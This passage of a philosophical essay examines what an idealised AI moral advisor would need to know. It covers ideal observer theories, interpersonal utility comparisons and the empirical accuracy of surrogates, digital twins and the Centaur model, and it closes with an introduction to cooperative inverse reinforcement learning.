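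Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose accepting the uncertainty and choosing whatever does best under the worst reward function that still fits the evidence. This is sensible when the remaining reward functions are fairly similar. If the advisor has not ruled out perverse planners, however, the rule leads to absurd advice about the tea. If the person chooses, they will take tea 90% of the time, which loses 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98 on average if they actually prefer coffee. Tossing a coin for them never loses more than 1.1 on average, so the cautious advisor would take the decision away from them. Leaving people to choose for themselves, as a way of giving them what they value, already assumes that they tend to choose what they value, so it is less neutral than it may look.

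## What moral judgement between people requires an advisor to know

Suppose an advisor has worked out what Ann and Ben each value, and a council asks it whether to move a bus route. Ann would get to work sooner, but Ben would have buses under his bedroom window. On the advisor's figures, the move is worth +3 to Ann and −2 to Ben, so the total is +1 and the council should go ahead. But Ben's reward function would fit his choices equally well if every number in it were doubled. The move would then be worth −4 to him, and the total would be −1.

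An advisor to Ben alone could ignore this ambiguity, but the council can't. Moving the route does more harm than good if one of Ben's units is worth more than 1.5 of Ann's, and neither person's choices show whether it is. The council has to make what philosophers and economists call an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that something matters more to one person than to another. Roderick Firth, R. M. Hare and John Harsanyi each imagined a judge who could decide such cases, but they gave their judges different ways of knowing other people's minds.

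### Firth's ideal observer

Firth holds that an action is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes Firth's observer as omniscient about non-ethical facts, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being.

Firth's ideal observer is "omnipercipient", meaning that it can imagine all the facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if it were perceiving them. Michael Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's reason for requiring this. (This is not the Campbell whose advisor relives lives as if in a dream.) People often treat strangers worse than their own brothers and sisters, and Firth thought this was largely because they cannot imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly.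 An omnipercipient observer would imagine Ann's extra half-hour at home and Ben's broken nights equally vividly. It would not add up any numbers, because on Firth's theory its reaction settles the matter.

Firth made his observer omniscient because he saw no other way to guarantee that it knew enough. Requiring it to know just the relevant facts would make the definition circular, because on his theory a fact is relevant if knowing it would change the ideal observer's reaction. Richard Brandt thought he could avoid the circle by starting with an observer who is disinterested and dispassionate but has no particular factual knowledge, and counting a fact as relevant if vivid awareness of it would change this observer's reaction. Firth replied with the case of a man who is engaged to one woman and marries another. An observer who doesn't know about the engagement won't react to the wedding as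 a broken promise, so Brandt's test will count the wedding as irrelevant even though it matters a great deal.

Michael Campbell repairs Brandt's proposal by testing each fact with every combination of the others. In his example, a husband gives his wife lilies. She smiles because they show he cares, and laughs because they remind her of something funny. An observer who already knows that she laughed may not react differently on learning that she smiled, and vice versa. But each fact makes a difference to an observer who doesn't know the other, so both are relevant. This works as a definition, but nobody could use it as a procedure, because with only 30 facts, each would need testing against 2^29 (about 540 million) combinations of the others. An AI advising the council would have to guess what was relevant about Ann and Ben before investigating them.

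Brandt also defended a relativist version of the theory. Two observers might know and imagine everything and still react differently, perhaps because one grew up in a noisy city and the other on a farm. Firth's formula refers to *any* ideal observer, so if these two disagreed, it would imply that moving the route was neither right nor wrong. More knowledge of Ann and Ben would not resolve the disagreement, because both observers already have all of it.

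A more practical worry is that nobody could tell how such a being would react. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that people can predict a bat's reactions without echolocating, and an ideal observer's without sharing its point of view. These predictions need to be reliable but not certain. There is no reason to believe that the observer's view of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though this is conceivable. Kawall is surely right about torture, which any sane observer would condemn. The bus route is harder, because a prediction can be reliable only if something makes one answer correct, and it is unclear what makes Ben's loss larger or smaller than Ann's gain.

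### Hare's archangel

Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) describes an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. Kawall counts it as a kind of ideal observer, but it uses its knowledge differently from Firth's observer. Hare argued that anyone who fully knows what it is like for Ben to want quiet will come to want, just as strongly, to have quiet if they were in Ben's place. The archangel therefore acquires one preference that matches Ben's and another that matches Ann's. Moral judgements must also be universal, so the archangel has to give the same verdict whether it would be in Ann's place or Ben's. The conflict between two people becomes a conflict between two preferences in one mind, and the archangel acts on the stronger.

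In Hare's own example, a driver wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. The owner would mildly prefer it to stay there. The driver takes on this preference, finds it weaker than the wish to park, and concludes that moving the bicycle is right.

Knowledge may not bring preferences with it in this way. Michael Campbell points out that vivid acquaintance with other people's experiences might only help a vindictive observer to hurt them. Hare can reply that the preference he has in mind concerns what should happen to the archangel itself if it were Ben, and even a vindictive being might care about that.

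The archangel's copy of Ben's preference must also be exactly as strong as the original. A copy twice as strong would lead to the same choices as long as the archangel considered only Ben's affairs. To notice the error, the archangel would already have to know how strong Ben's preference was on a scale that also applied to Ann's. Comparing the two preferences is easy once both are in one mind, but putting them there at the right strength is the same problem the council started with.

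### Harsanyi's impartial observer

John Harsanyi's observer needs no concern for anybody else. It reaches a verdict by asking what would be best for itself if it did not know who it was going to be:

1. The observer considers being Ann under the new route and being Ben under the new route. Being Ben includes having his tastes and his light sleep, so it doesn't matter whether the observer itself would mind the buses.
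2. It assumes an equal chance of being each person.
3. It chooses as the standard theory of rational choice under risk requires, multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.
4. Because it would have Ben's tastes if it were Ben, it takes Ben's utility as the value of being Ben, and Ann's as the value of being Ann.

For the bus route this gives

½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5,

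so the observer favours the move. With *n* people it gives each a chance of 1/*n*, and the result is the average of everyone's utilities. If the number of people is fixed, whatever raises the average also raises the total, which is how Harsanyi hoped to justify utilitarianism.

To do this calculation, the observer must know whom the policy affects and how. It must also know everyone's tastes well enough to predict their choices between gambles, since those choices determine the relative sizes of the numbers on each person's scale. Finally, it must know how many of Ann's units equal one of Ben's, because doubling Ben's scale would make the result 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the observer would oppose the move. It does not need to know whether Ann or Ben is better off to begin with, because only the changes affect the ranking. A judge who wanted to give priority to the worse off would also need to know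 this.

Hammond, in *Extending the Original Position*, proposes letting the observer choose the chances of becoming each person, and argues that a single measure of social welfare then emerges. In the bus route example, suppose the observer has a probability *p* of being Ben and 1 − *p* of being Ann. If Ben's units are the same size as Ann's, the observer favours the move when 3(1 − *p*) is greater than 2*p*, so *p* must be below 60%. If his units are twice as large, *p* must be below 3/7, or about 43%. The probability at which the observer changes its mind therefore shows how it compares Ann with Ben. It does not show that the comparison is correct, and another observer might change its mind at a different probability.

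### Shared causes without shared preferences

Harsanyi argued that all observers would agree. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs his argument and finds a mistake that matters for any advisor who hopes to settle comparisons with a complete science of the mind.

The argument concerns what economists call extended preferences, which are preferences about living in certain conditions with a certain person's characteristics. People seem to differ in these preferences. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects a financial adviser would prefer the reverse. But every such difference has a cause, such as upbringing or education. Given a complete list of these causes, the laws of psychology would provide one formula for everybody's preferences. If the lives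 being compared also include all these causes, the formula seems to rank every life on a single scale.

Broome replies that a universal formula can describe many different sets of preferences without ranking lives across them. In his example, someone's preferences between comfort (*c*) and excitement (*e*) depend on their age (*t*), and this formula represents them:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

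The formula does not show which age is better for a person, because age is a cause of the preferences in the formula and the formula does not represent any preferences about age. For a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, it gives about 3.8 at age 20 and 4.0 at 80, so the person appears slightly better off when old. Multiplying the formula by 100/*t* does not change what the person prefers at any given age, but it changes the results to about 18.9 at 20 and 5.0 at 80, so the person appears better off when young.

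Ben's doubled scale is an example of this. An advisor could know every cause of Ann's and Ben's preferences, and the law that connects causes with preferences, and still double the numbers for people with Ben's causes. A full simulation of both of them would not prevent this, since it would reproduce the same causes and choices.

Broome also considers a reply he finds in Harsanyi and the economist Kenneth Arrow. If someone took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of their own personality would remain. How good this would be for them is therefore just how good Ben's life is for Ben, and the answer must be the same whoever imagines it. Broome accepts this, but he doubts that people's preferences between such lives would agree, even if everyone were rational and well informed. The academic values adding to knowledge and the financial adviser values luxury, and Broome doubts that either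 is mistaken or that there is always a fact about which life is better.

Later work has not repaired the argument. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* objects that Harsanyi's observer must imagine acquiring each person's attributes, including some it could not possibly have. For an AI, having been born to Ben's mother may be one of these. According to *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), a theory based on extended preferences must contradict the ordinary view that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well, provide too few comparisons, or accept other odd commitments. Hammond treats a person's type as both a cause and an object of preference. This allows preferences about being Ann or being Ben, but does not by itself explain why everyone should have the same ones.

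Broome is sure that people can make these comparisons. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) blames the difficulty on the doctrine that information about well-being can come only from preferences, and that doctrine seems the right thing to give up. Nobody seriously doubts that a broken leg is worse for Ben than a late bus is for Ann, although rescaling Ben's numbers could make the broken leg look trivial.

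### Whether feelings or brains could fix the scale

Knowing what experiences are like might supply the scale if preferences can't. An advisor who knew exactly how Ben's sleepless nights and Ann's easier mornings felt could compare them the way a person compares their own toothache with their own pleasure in a meal. This may be the best reason for wanting an advisor with phenomenal knowledge, or with the total empathy that Zagzebski ascribes to God. An advisor can learn what an experience is worth to someone like Ben from the ratings of people who have had it, but those ratings don't show that one person's 7 out of 10 is as intense as another's.

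But an advisor has to acquire this knowledge somehow, and an AI that imagined Ben's nights as twice as bad as they are would predict his choices as well as one that imagined them accurately. Even perfect acquaintance with feelings would cover only part of what people value. Ben may want the council to spare some trees that he will never see again, and no experience of his would correspond to their being cut down.

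Brain measurements might help to check how intense people's feelings are. Michael Campbell thinks his own ideal observer doesn't need extraordinary imagination, because facts about welfare are physical and a complete neuroscience would reveal them. Suppose the new route raises a signal associated with pleasure by 30 in Ann's brain and lowers it by 40 in Ben's. If equal signals mean equal feelings, the move does more harm than good. But if Ben's brain produces signals twice as large as Ann's for the same intensity of feeling, his 40 corresponds to her 20, and the move does more good than harm. Comparing their feelings therefore requires an assumption about how signals relate to feelings in different brains.

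Some assumptions of this kind are hard to reject. If Ann and Ben had identical brains in identical states, it would be bizarre to say that one of them felt everything twice as much. Broome's rescaling doesn't allow it either, since the multiplier depends on the causes of preference and theirs would be the same. Real people are built alike, and it is reasonable to think that small differences between their brains usually go with small differences in intensity. An advisor could then use many signs together, such as hormones, lost sleep, facial expressions and what people give up to avoid something. If Ben reacted to most things about as Ann did on all of these signs, it would be unlikely that one of them felt everything twice as much. The comparison becomes less reliable as minds become less alike, so it would be less reliable between an adult and a newborn, and even less so between an adult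 and an octopus.

Rough comparisons are often good enough. If Ann gained 30 from the move and Ben lost 2, it would be justified unless his units were more than 15 times the size of hers. In the original case, where the threshold is 1.5, an advisor may remain uncertain, and averaging over the possibilities does not solve the problem. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that Ben's units are the same size as Ann's or twice as large. Measured in Ann's units, Ben's expected loss is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, which exactly cancels her gain of 3. Measured in Ben's units, Ann's expected gain is (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25, which exceeds his loss of 2. The same beliefs about Ann and Ben therefore support indifference if the advisor holds Ann's units fixed, and moving the route if it holds Ben's fixed.

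A designer could avoid measurement by giving everyone the same range, from 0 for their worst possible outcome to 1 for their best. If Ann's range was 30 on the original figures and Ben's was 10, Ann would gain 3/30 = 0.1 from the move and Ben would lose 2/10 = 0.2, so the council should leave the route alone. This rule might be a fair way to give people equal influence, but it is a poor way to find out who has more at stake, because it assumes that the difference between their best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone.

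### The artificial moral advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their artificial moral advisor, an AI system, on Firth's observer and left the user to weigh people against each other. The software gathers facts, applies the user's own moral criteria and recommends the option that best fits those criteria. It could tell someone committed to recycling which bin to use for a paper cup, or help a customer who cares about animals to choose eggs. The user needn't have a moral theory, because the software could ask what they think is appropriate in various situations and infer rules from the answers.

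Like Firth's observer, the advisor would be dispassionate and consistent, and it would favour no one unless its user told it to. But working software can't collect every fact, so it uses the user's values to decide which facts are relevant. Its advice therefore takes the form "if these are your principles, you should do this". If a user who thinks sleep matters more than punctuality asked about the bus route, it would look up the noise levels and the timetable and advise against the move. It would not have to know what Ann or Ben was feeling.

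This makes the system much easier to build, but it would serve a cruel user as efficiently as a kind one. Giubilini and Savulescu propose basic filters, chosen with the help of moral experts, to stop the software from ever recommending killing or stealing, for example. They accept that it would then give no useful advice in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. They also expect some of its recommendations to surprise people into revising their principles. A user who asks for utilitarian advice and is told to give away half their income may decide to give a third instead, or decide that they are not a utilitarian. That depends on users arguing with the software, because one who simply obeyed it would learn nothing about their own values.

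Most of those values, such as "reduce suffering", don't determine how to weigh Ann against Ben. If the user has no view about the comparison, the advisor must either ask or make an assumption that the user may never notice.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, apply a related idea to deciding who should receive a donated kidney. They want AI to help correct for ignorance, confusion and bias in human moral judgement, and they combine general principles with evidence about what people judge. Such a system needs to know what people would think about the allocation if they were better informed. It does not need to measure how much the kidney is worth to each patient, provided that people already weigh the patients sensibly when making those judgements.

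Other critics have questioned whether such advice would work on real people. An abstract quoted in the online post *Tired* uses moral psychology to argue that proposals for artificial moral advisors face several challenges that AI ethicists have largely neglected. Giubilini and Savulescu themselves cite evidence that emotion and intuition drive most moral judgements, which gives some reason to expect people to ignore correct advice when it feels wrong.

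### Whether the advisor needs empathy

Adam Smith made sympathy central to moral judgement. In the passages Michael Campbell quotes, an impartial spectator imagines being in someone else's place and approves of that person's feelings if the spectator comes to share them. David Hume noticed that sympathy is stronger for people who are close to us, and thought moral judgement has to correct for this by taking a more general point of view. Firth went further and gave his observer no love or compassion. He thought they are useful to a judge only because they are closely related to knowledge and disinterestedness, which his observer already has.

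Unlike Firth, Michael Campbell requires his ideal observer to care about the welfare of every conscious creature. But he thinks the observer can care without imagining each experience. A friend of his loathes beetroot but buys him beetroot crisps, without picturing what it is like to enjoy them. The friend needs to know that Campbell likes the crisps and to want him to have what he likes. Campbell allows that people may need imagination to start caring about others, but argues that they can keep caring without it.

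Giubilini and Savulescu reach a similar conclusion about emotion in general. In their view, emotions draw attention to morally important features of a situation and stand in for calculations that people have no time to make, and software could do both with less bias. They admit that it could not replace the emotions by which people approve of an action and are moved to do it. They cite people with brain damage who know how they ought to behave but no longer behave that way. If software only gives advice, the user can supply this motivation. A superintelligence that acted on its own conclusions would need some equivalent, whether or not it felt anything, because a system could predict exactly how much a policy would hurt Ben and still be indifferent.

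Most people also use empathy to compare Ann with Ben, by imagining each position in turn and noticing which seems worse. This method is biased, and it may be little better than guessing for people whose minds are very different from one's own. An advisor without empathy would avoid the bias but would need another source of comparisons, such as brain measurements or the judgements of people who have empathy. If it relied on people's judgements, it would have to correct them for the partiality that Hume described, which it could do only if it already had some idea of what an unbiased comparison would be.

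## How well current AI systems predict individual people

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, most US states ask a relative to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. The relative is doing part of an idealised advisor's job for one person, and researchers have measured how well relatives do it.

### Relatives and patients

Researchers usually test how well relatives predict a patient's treatment choices by describing an imaginary illness, asking the patient which treatments they would want, and asking a relative to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that relatives were right about 68% of the time across 16 studies with 2,595 pairs. Relatives chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did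 worse. A review of dementia studies, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a similar median accuracy of 71%.

It is unclear whether discussing a patient's wishes beforehand helps others predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* cites a study of couples in which advance planning was not associated with how accurately people reported their partners' preferences. But in one experiment in the dementia review, relatives who had heard the patient discuss their values made better predictions than those who had not.

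Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4%. (These scenarios were probably easier than average.)

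*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, shows how relatives' predictions can be accurate overall yet miss most of the patients who would refuse treatment. In one scenario, 200 patients decided whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug. Relatives predicted 96% of the decisions correctly, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. The relatives identified only one of the five patients who would refuse.

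A statistic called kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Patients and relatives each said yes 97.5% of the time, so they would have agreed by chance in

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1%

of cases. They actually agreed in 96%, which is 0.9 points out of a possible 4.9, for a kappa of about 0.18. This was the highest value in any of the four scenarios.

These results have led some researchers to propose patient preference predictors, algorithms that estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. Early versions would use the preferences of similar patients, and a personalised version would learn from the patient's own writings and records. When *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* asked 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients, 21 supported the idea, though many wanted relatives to decide how to use the predictions. The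 other five would not use a predictor because they had decided based on the patient's best interests rather than what the patient would have chosen, so a more accurate prediction would not have changed their minds.

### Simulations built from interviews

The best-known attempt to simulate particular people with a language model is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in a paper now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions as that person. Some of the questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. In the 2024 version of the paper, the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the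 people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

A 2026 revision repeats the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 for 1,052 participants. It adds a version that also uses the person's answers to other survey questions, and compares the results with several simpler predictions.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
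| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a relative accuracy of about 92%. But giving everybody the most common answer achieves 59.3/79.5, or about 75%, without any knowledge of the person. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% a method closes. The simulations close 13.5 of the 20.2 points, or about two-thirds, while demographic details close about a twentieth. This is good evidence that the simulations capture something about individuals.

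Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Two hours of conversation may be more than necessary, since randomly removing 80% of the transcript reduced the model's accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

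The simulations were much less successful with money at stake. Participants played five games in which they could, for instance, share a sum with a stranger or keep it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information were wrong by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations based on demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. This suggests that individuals' choices were partly stable, but a long interview did not help the model predict them.

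### What the scores measure

Suppose Ann, Ben, Fred and Susan each rate how much they like jazz from 1 to 7, and three models predict their ratings. A model's accuracy here is 100% minus its average error as a percentage of the scale's 6-point range.

| | Ann | Ben | Fred | Susan | Average | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | | |
| Model 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 83% | None |
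| Model 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 67% | −1 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 1 |

Model 1 predicts the group's average rating exactly but does not distinguish between individuals. Model 2 matches both the average and the spread of ratings but is wrong about who likes jazz. Model 3 overestimates the average but ranks people correctly by how much they like jazz. Models 1 and 3 have the same accuracy. If people's own ratings were 90% accurate on a retest, Model 1 would have a relative accuracy of 93%.

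A concert promoter who only wants to know how popular jazz is should use Model 1 or 2, but an advisor choosing which two of the four to send to a concert needs Model 3. Many researchers have tested only for the first use. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply such predictions and found that 35 checked only averages. Six compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions, but none of those six compared its results with the results of predicting the average answer for everyone.

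Even AI predictions of average opinion are unreliable on unfamiliar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Trump's approval rating is easy to find in published polls, so a model may know it without simulating anyone well.

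### Digital twins on new questions

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that is given one person's record and answers as that person. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The twins then predicted each participant's responses to 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biases. Their accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for participants' own answers when retested. The twins were therefore 88% as accurate as the retest.

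Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their views on hiring algorithms and their willingness to share misinformation. Twins with the full record were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for a model with only demographic details and 73.4% for one with no personal information. Across people, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. With demographic details alone it was 0.145, so the full record made the twins slightly better at ranking people.

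The twins look good in one study and poor in the other largely because the studies use different measures. Ahn and colleagues recalculated the results of the first study and found that the average of other participants' answers achieved 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins. The average also beat the language model in the other three datasets. The comparison puts the twins at some disadvantage because they had no access to other people's answers to the same questions, and an advisor facing a new question would not have them either. But it shows that a relative accuracy of 88% is no evidence that a twin captures what distinguishes one person from others.

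Some people may be impossible to predict because they answer at random, but this explains only part of the failure. Ahn and colleagues measured how far each person's answers differed from the average, then used repeated answers to separate stable differences from changing ones. About 61% of the variance was stable. Of this, 6 percentage points came from people answering higher or lower in general, and 55 came from their reactions to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The twins recovered about a tenth of those 55 points.

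An ideal advisor could predict people considerably better than their own earlier answers do, because a single earlier answer contains noise. The correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions was 0.612, so the earlier deviation explains 0.612², or about 37%, of the variance in the later one. A predictor that knew the stable part of each person's deviation exactly would explain 61%. The twins explained about 5%.

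Training a model further on human answers made the spread of its predictions more realistic but made it worse at predicting which person would give which answer. In the data from Peng's new studies, the spread rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, while the share of variance that the model explained through people's reactions to particular questions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. This is the same pattern as in Model 2.

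Park's simulations did much better than this on the General Social Survey. The newer model may be part of the reason, but a much smaller open model given the same interviews and survey answers reached 69.0% without special training, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 on Peng's new studies. More likely, Park's model did better because it had information closely related to the questions. Knowing someone's view of one public institution helps a lot in predicting their view of another, but very little in predicting how they will react to an unfamiliar experiment. The same pattern appears in Ahn's results, where the twins did far better on policy opinions than on anything else.

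*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The study used answers that people in a Dutch household panel gave before 2023 to predict their later ones. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers to the panel's regular surveys with no personal information, and 50.7% with demographic details. The best result was 53.6%, from a Gemini model that also had a summary of the person's history and their most relevant earlier answers. Selecting relevant answers made a more consistent difference than the choice of model.

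The predictions were best for people with common patterns of answers and worst for people with rare ones. This is a problem for an advisor, because general advice would serve people with ordinary preferences fairly well anyway. The problem persists in more recent work. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models predict people's personality questionnaire results from their writing, and found that many models make nearly the same predictions for everyone, even where their average error is low.

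### Centaur

Centaur predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, and its only information about a person is what they do during the experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) made it by training the language model Llama on written transcripts of 160 experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Given the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

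Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. On a logarithmic measure of error, where lower is better, Centaur scored 0.44, specialised psychological models 0.56 and Llama without the training 0.58. This means Centaur typically gave the choice people actually made a probability of 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama when the researchers changed the story, added a third slot machine or used logic problems, which were absent from its training.

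Critics doubt that Centaur gets these results by representing what participants are trying to do. If someone has picked the left machine nine times in a row, a model can predict "left" again with good accuracy even if it doesn't understand the game. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar possibility, and Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, consider understanding instructions to be Centaur's fundamental limitation. This matters for an advisor because a model that relies on past choices may fail when new instructions or facts give the person a reason to choose differently.

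Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than simulating a whole session, in which the model has to continue from its own earlier choices and small errors can accumulate. Binz and colleagues simulated whole sessions of three experiments and found that Centaur's behaviour resembled the human population's, including the different strategies people use. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested both prediction and simulation on further tasks and concluded that Centaur is not yet a satisfactory synthetic participant.

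Binz and colleagues offer some evidence that Centaur has learned something specific to humans. In a study where participants predicted another player's moves in economic games, Centaur predicted human players with 64% accuracy but artificial players with only 35%. Orr and colleagues object to the general approach, arguing that a system of this kind could be trained to fit almost any data with statistical regularities, human or not. Both points can be true. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that to find out whether Centaur works as people do, researchers must examine its internal design as well as its output.

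Centaur's success with strangers in a laboratory does not make it a good model of a particular person. Peng and colleagues' digital twins did worse when based on Centaur than when based on GPT-4.1, though this may be because Centaur is built on an older Llama model. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a similar result from Psych-201, a later collection of behavioural data, where giving ordinary chat models a description of the person did not improve predictions of individuals.

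### From answers to attitudes

All these tests measure behavioural knowledge. The relatives, Park's simulations, the digital twins and Centaur all predicted what people would say or choose. Survey questions about opinions also give some evidence of whether the predictor knows people's attitudes, because people usually answer them sincerely. If a model correctly predicts that Susan will say she distrusts banks, and she means it, the model has got her attitude right in one respect.

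That evidence is weaker where people have a reason to misreport themselves. Peng and colleagues found that their twins tracked individuals less well on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and tended to give that answer. Another gap appears in the money games used by Park and colleagues, who suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on those values when there is something to gain. An advisor that learned about Ben from a long interview might know what he says about generosity but be wrong about how generous he is.

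Digital twins also tend to be better informed and more rational than the people they imitate. Toubia and colleagues asked people and their twins how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after mentioning a high or a low number. The number influenced people's estimates, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. The researchers also asked whether respondents would take a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them, against a flu with a 10% chance of killing those who caught it. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of the twins did.

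Toubia and colleagues ask whether twins should count as "improved" humans, which is close to what an idealised advisor is supposed to be. A twin of Fred that knew where the diamond was would wrongly predict that he would ask for box B, but it would be right about which box to give him. It is much less clear that the twin is an improvement in the vaccine case. Some people may refuse because they have misjudged the risks, and others because they think it worse to die from a vaccine than from a disease. A twin that accepts on behalf of both groups corrects the first group's mistake but overrules the second group's values. It may also accept only because it favours medical treatment in general, since the same twins judged a doctor's decision favourably whether or not the operation succeeded. An advisor can't tell which of these has happened from a prediction error, or from a correct prediction,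 for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

De Font-Reaulx points out that people have values they never get a chance to show. Music services predict well which unfamiliar bands someone will like because they have data on millions of other listeners. This method is less promising for circumstances peculiar to one person, and it fails for things that have never happened to anyone. De Font-Reaulx proposes instead inferring what people will value from their other values and their beliefs about how the world works. This might help predict the reactions to particular questions that digital twins miss. If Susan dislikes a hiring algorithm because she cares about being able to appeal, a model could use that reason to predict her view of an automated parking fine, even if the two questions seemed very different. The tests described here score only the final answer, so a lucky guess would score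 the same as a correct prediction based on Susan's reason.

### Reading experience from the brain

Binz and colleagues used the numbers Centaur computes internally to predict people's brain activity, recorded in scans during a choice task and while reading sentences. Training the model on human choices improved these predictions. This is modest evidence about mechanism, since it suggests that Centaur and the brain represent some of the same information. It doesn't show that they process that information in the same way, and it isn't evidence about what the participants felt.

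Brain decoding programs reconstruct roughly what someone is seeing or hearing from a brain scan alone. Researchers train such a program on recordings of the person's brain activity, made while the person looks at pictures or listens to stories. A similar program could learn to estimate pain from scans paired with people's ratings of their pain. This could be very useful to an advisor, because it might detect pain in a patient who cannot speak or in someone who says they are fine.

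But the program learns from the pictures, stories or ratings, and it gives its results in the same terms. It can correctly label an experience "red" or "pain, 7 out of 10" without grasping what the experience is like. Mary could have built a perfect colour decoder in her black-and-white room and used it to identify which visitors were seeing red, and she would still have learned something when she left.

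Decoding would not settle whose pain is worse, because a decoder trained on pain ratings will output 7 for both Ann and Ben if both rate their pain as 7.

Decoding would come closer to phenomenal knowledge if the advisor could, like RoboMary, use the decoded state to put itself into a corresponding one. It would then rely on the scan for the details of the patient's experience and on its own capacity for experience for the rest. Today's decoders produce only pictures, words and numbers. A person who sees this output may be able to imagine the patient's pain, but only by drawing on their own experience of pain.

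## Value learning that asks people instead of modelling them completely

An AI that can't predict what Susan will say about something new can ask her. In several proposals based on this idea, the AI starts out unsure what people want and learns it from them as it works, so it needs much less access to their minds than CEV does.

### A game in which only the person knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with two problems in learning values by watching. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning, and adopts the reward function it infers, will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot aim at the person's reward instead. The second is that people who do a task efficiently often teach it poorly. Somebody making coffee as fast as possible won't show the robot where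 the spare coffee is, and a robot that only watches can't ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats value learning as a game between a person and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other did. They receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's reward function. The person knows this function, while the robot has only probabilities for what it might be. Both therefore gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, although nobody has programmed these behaviours.

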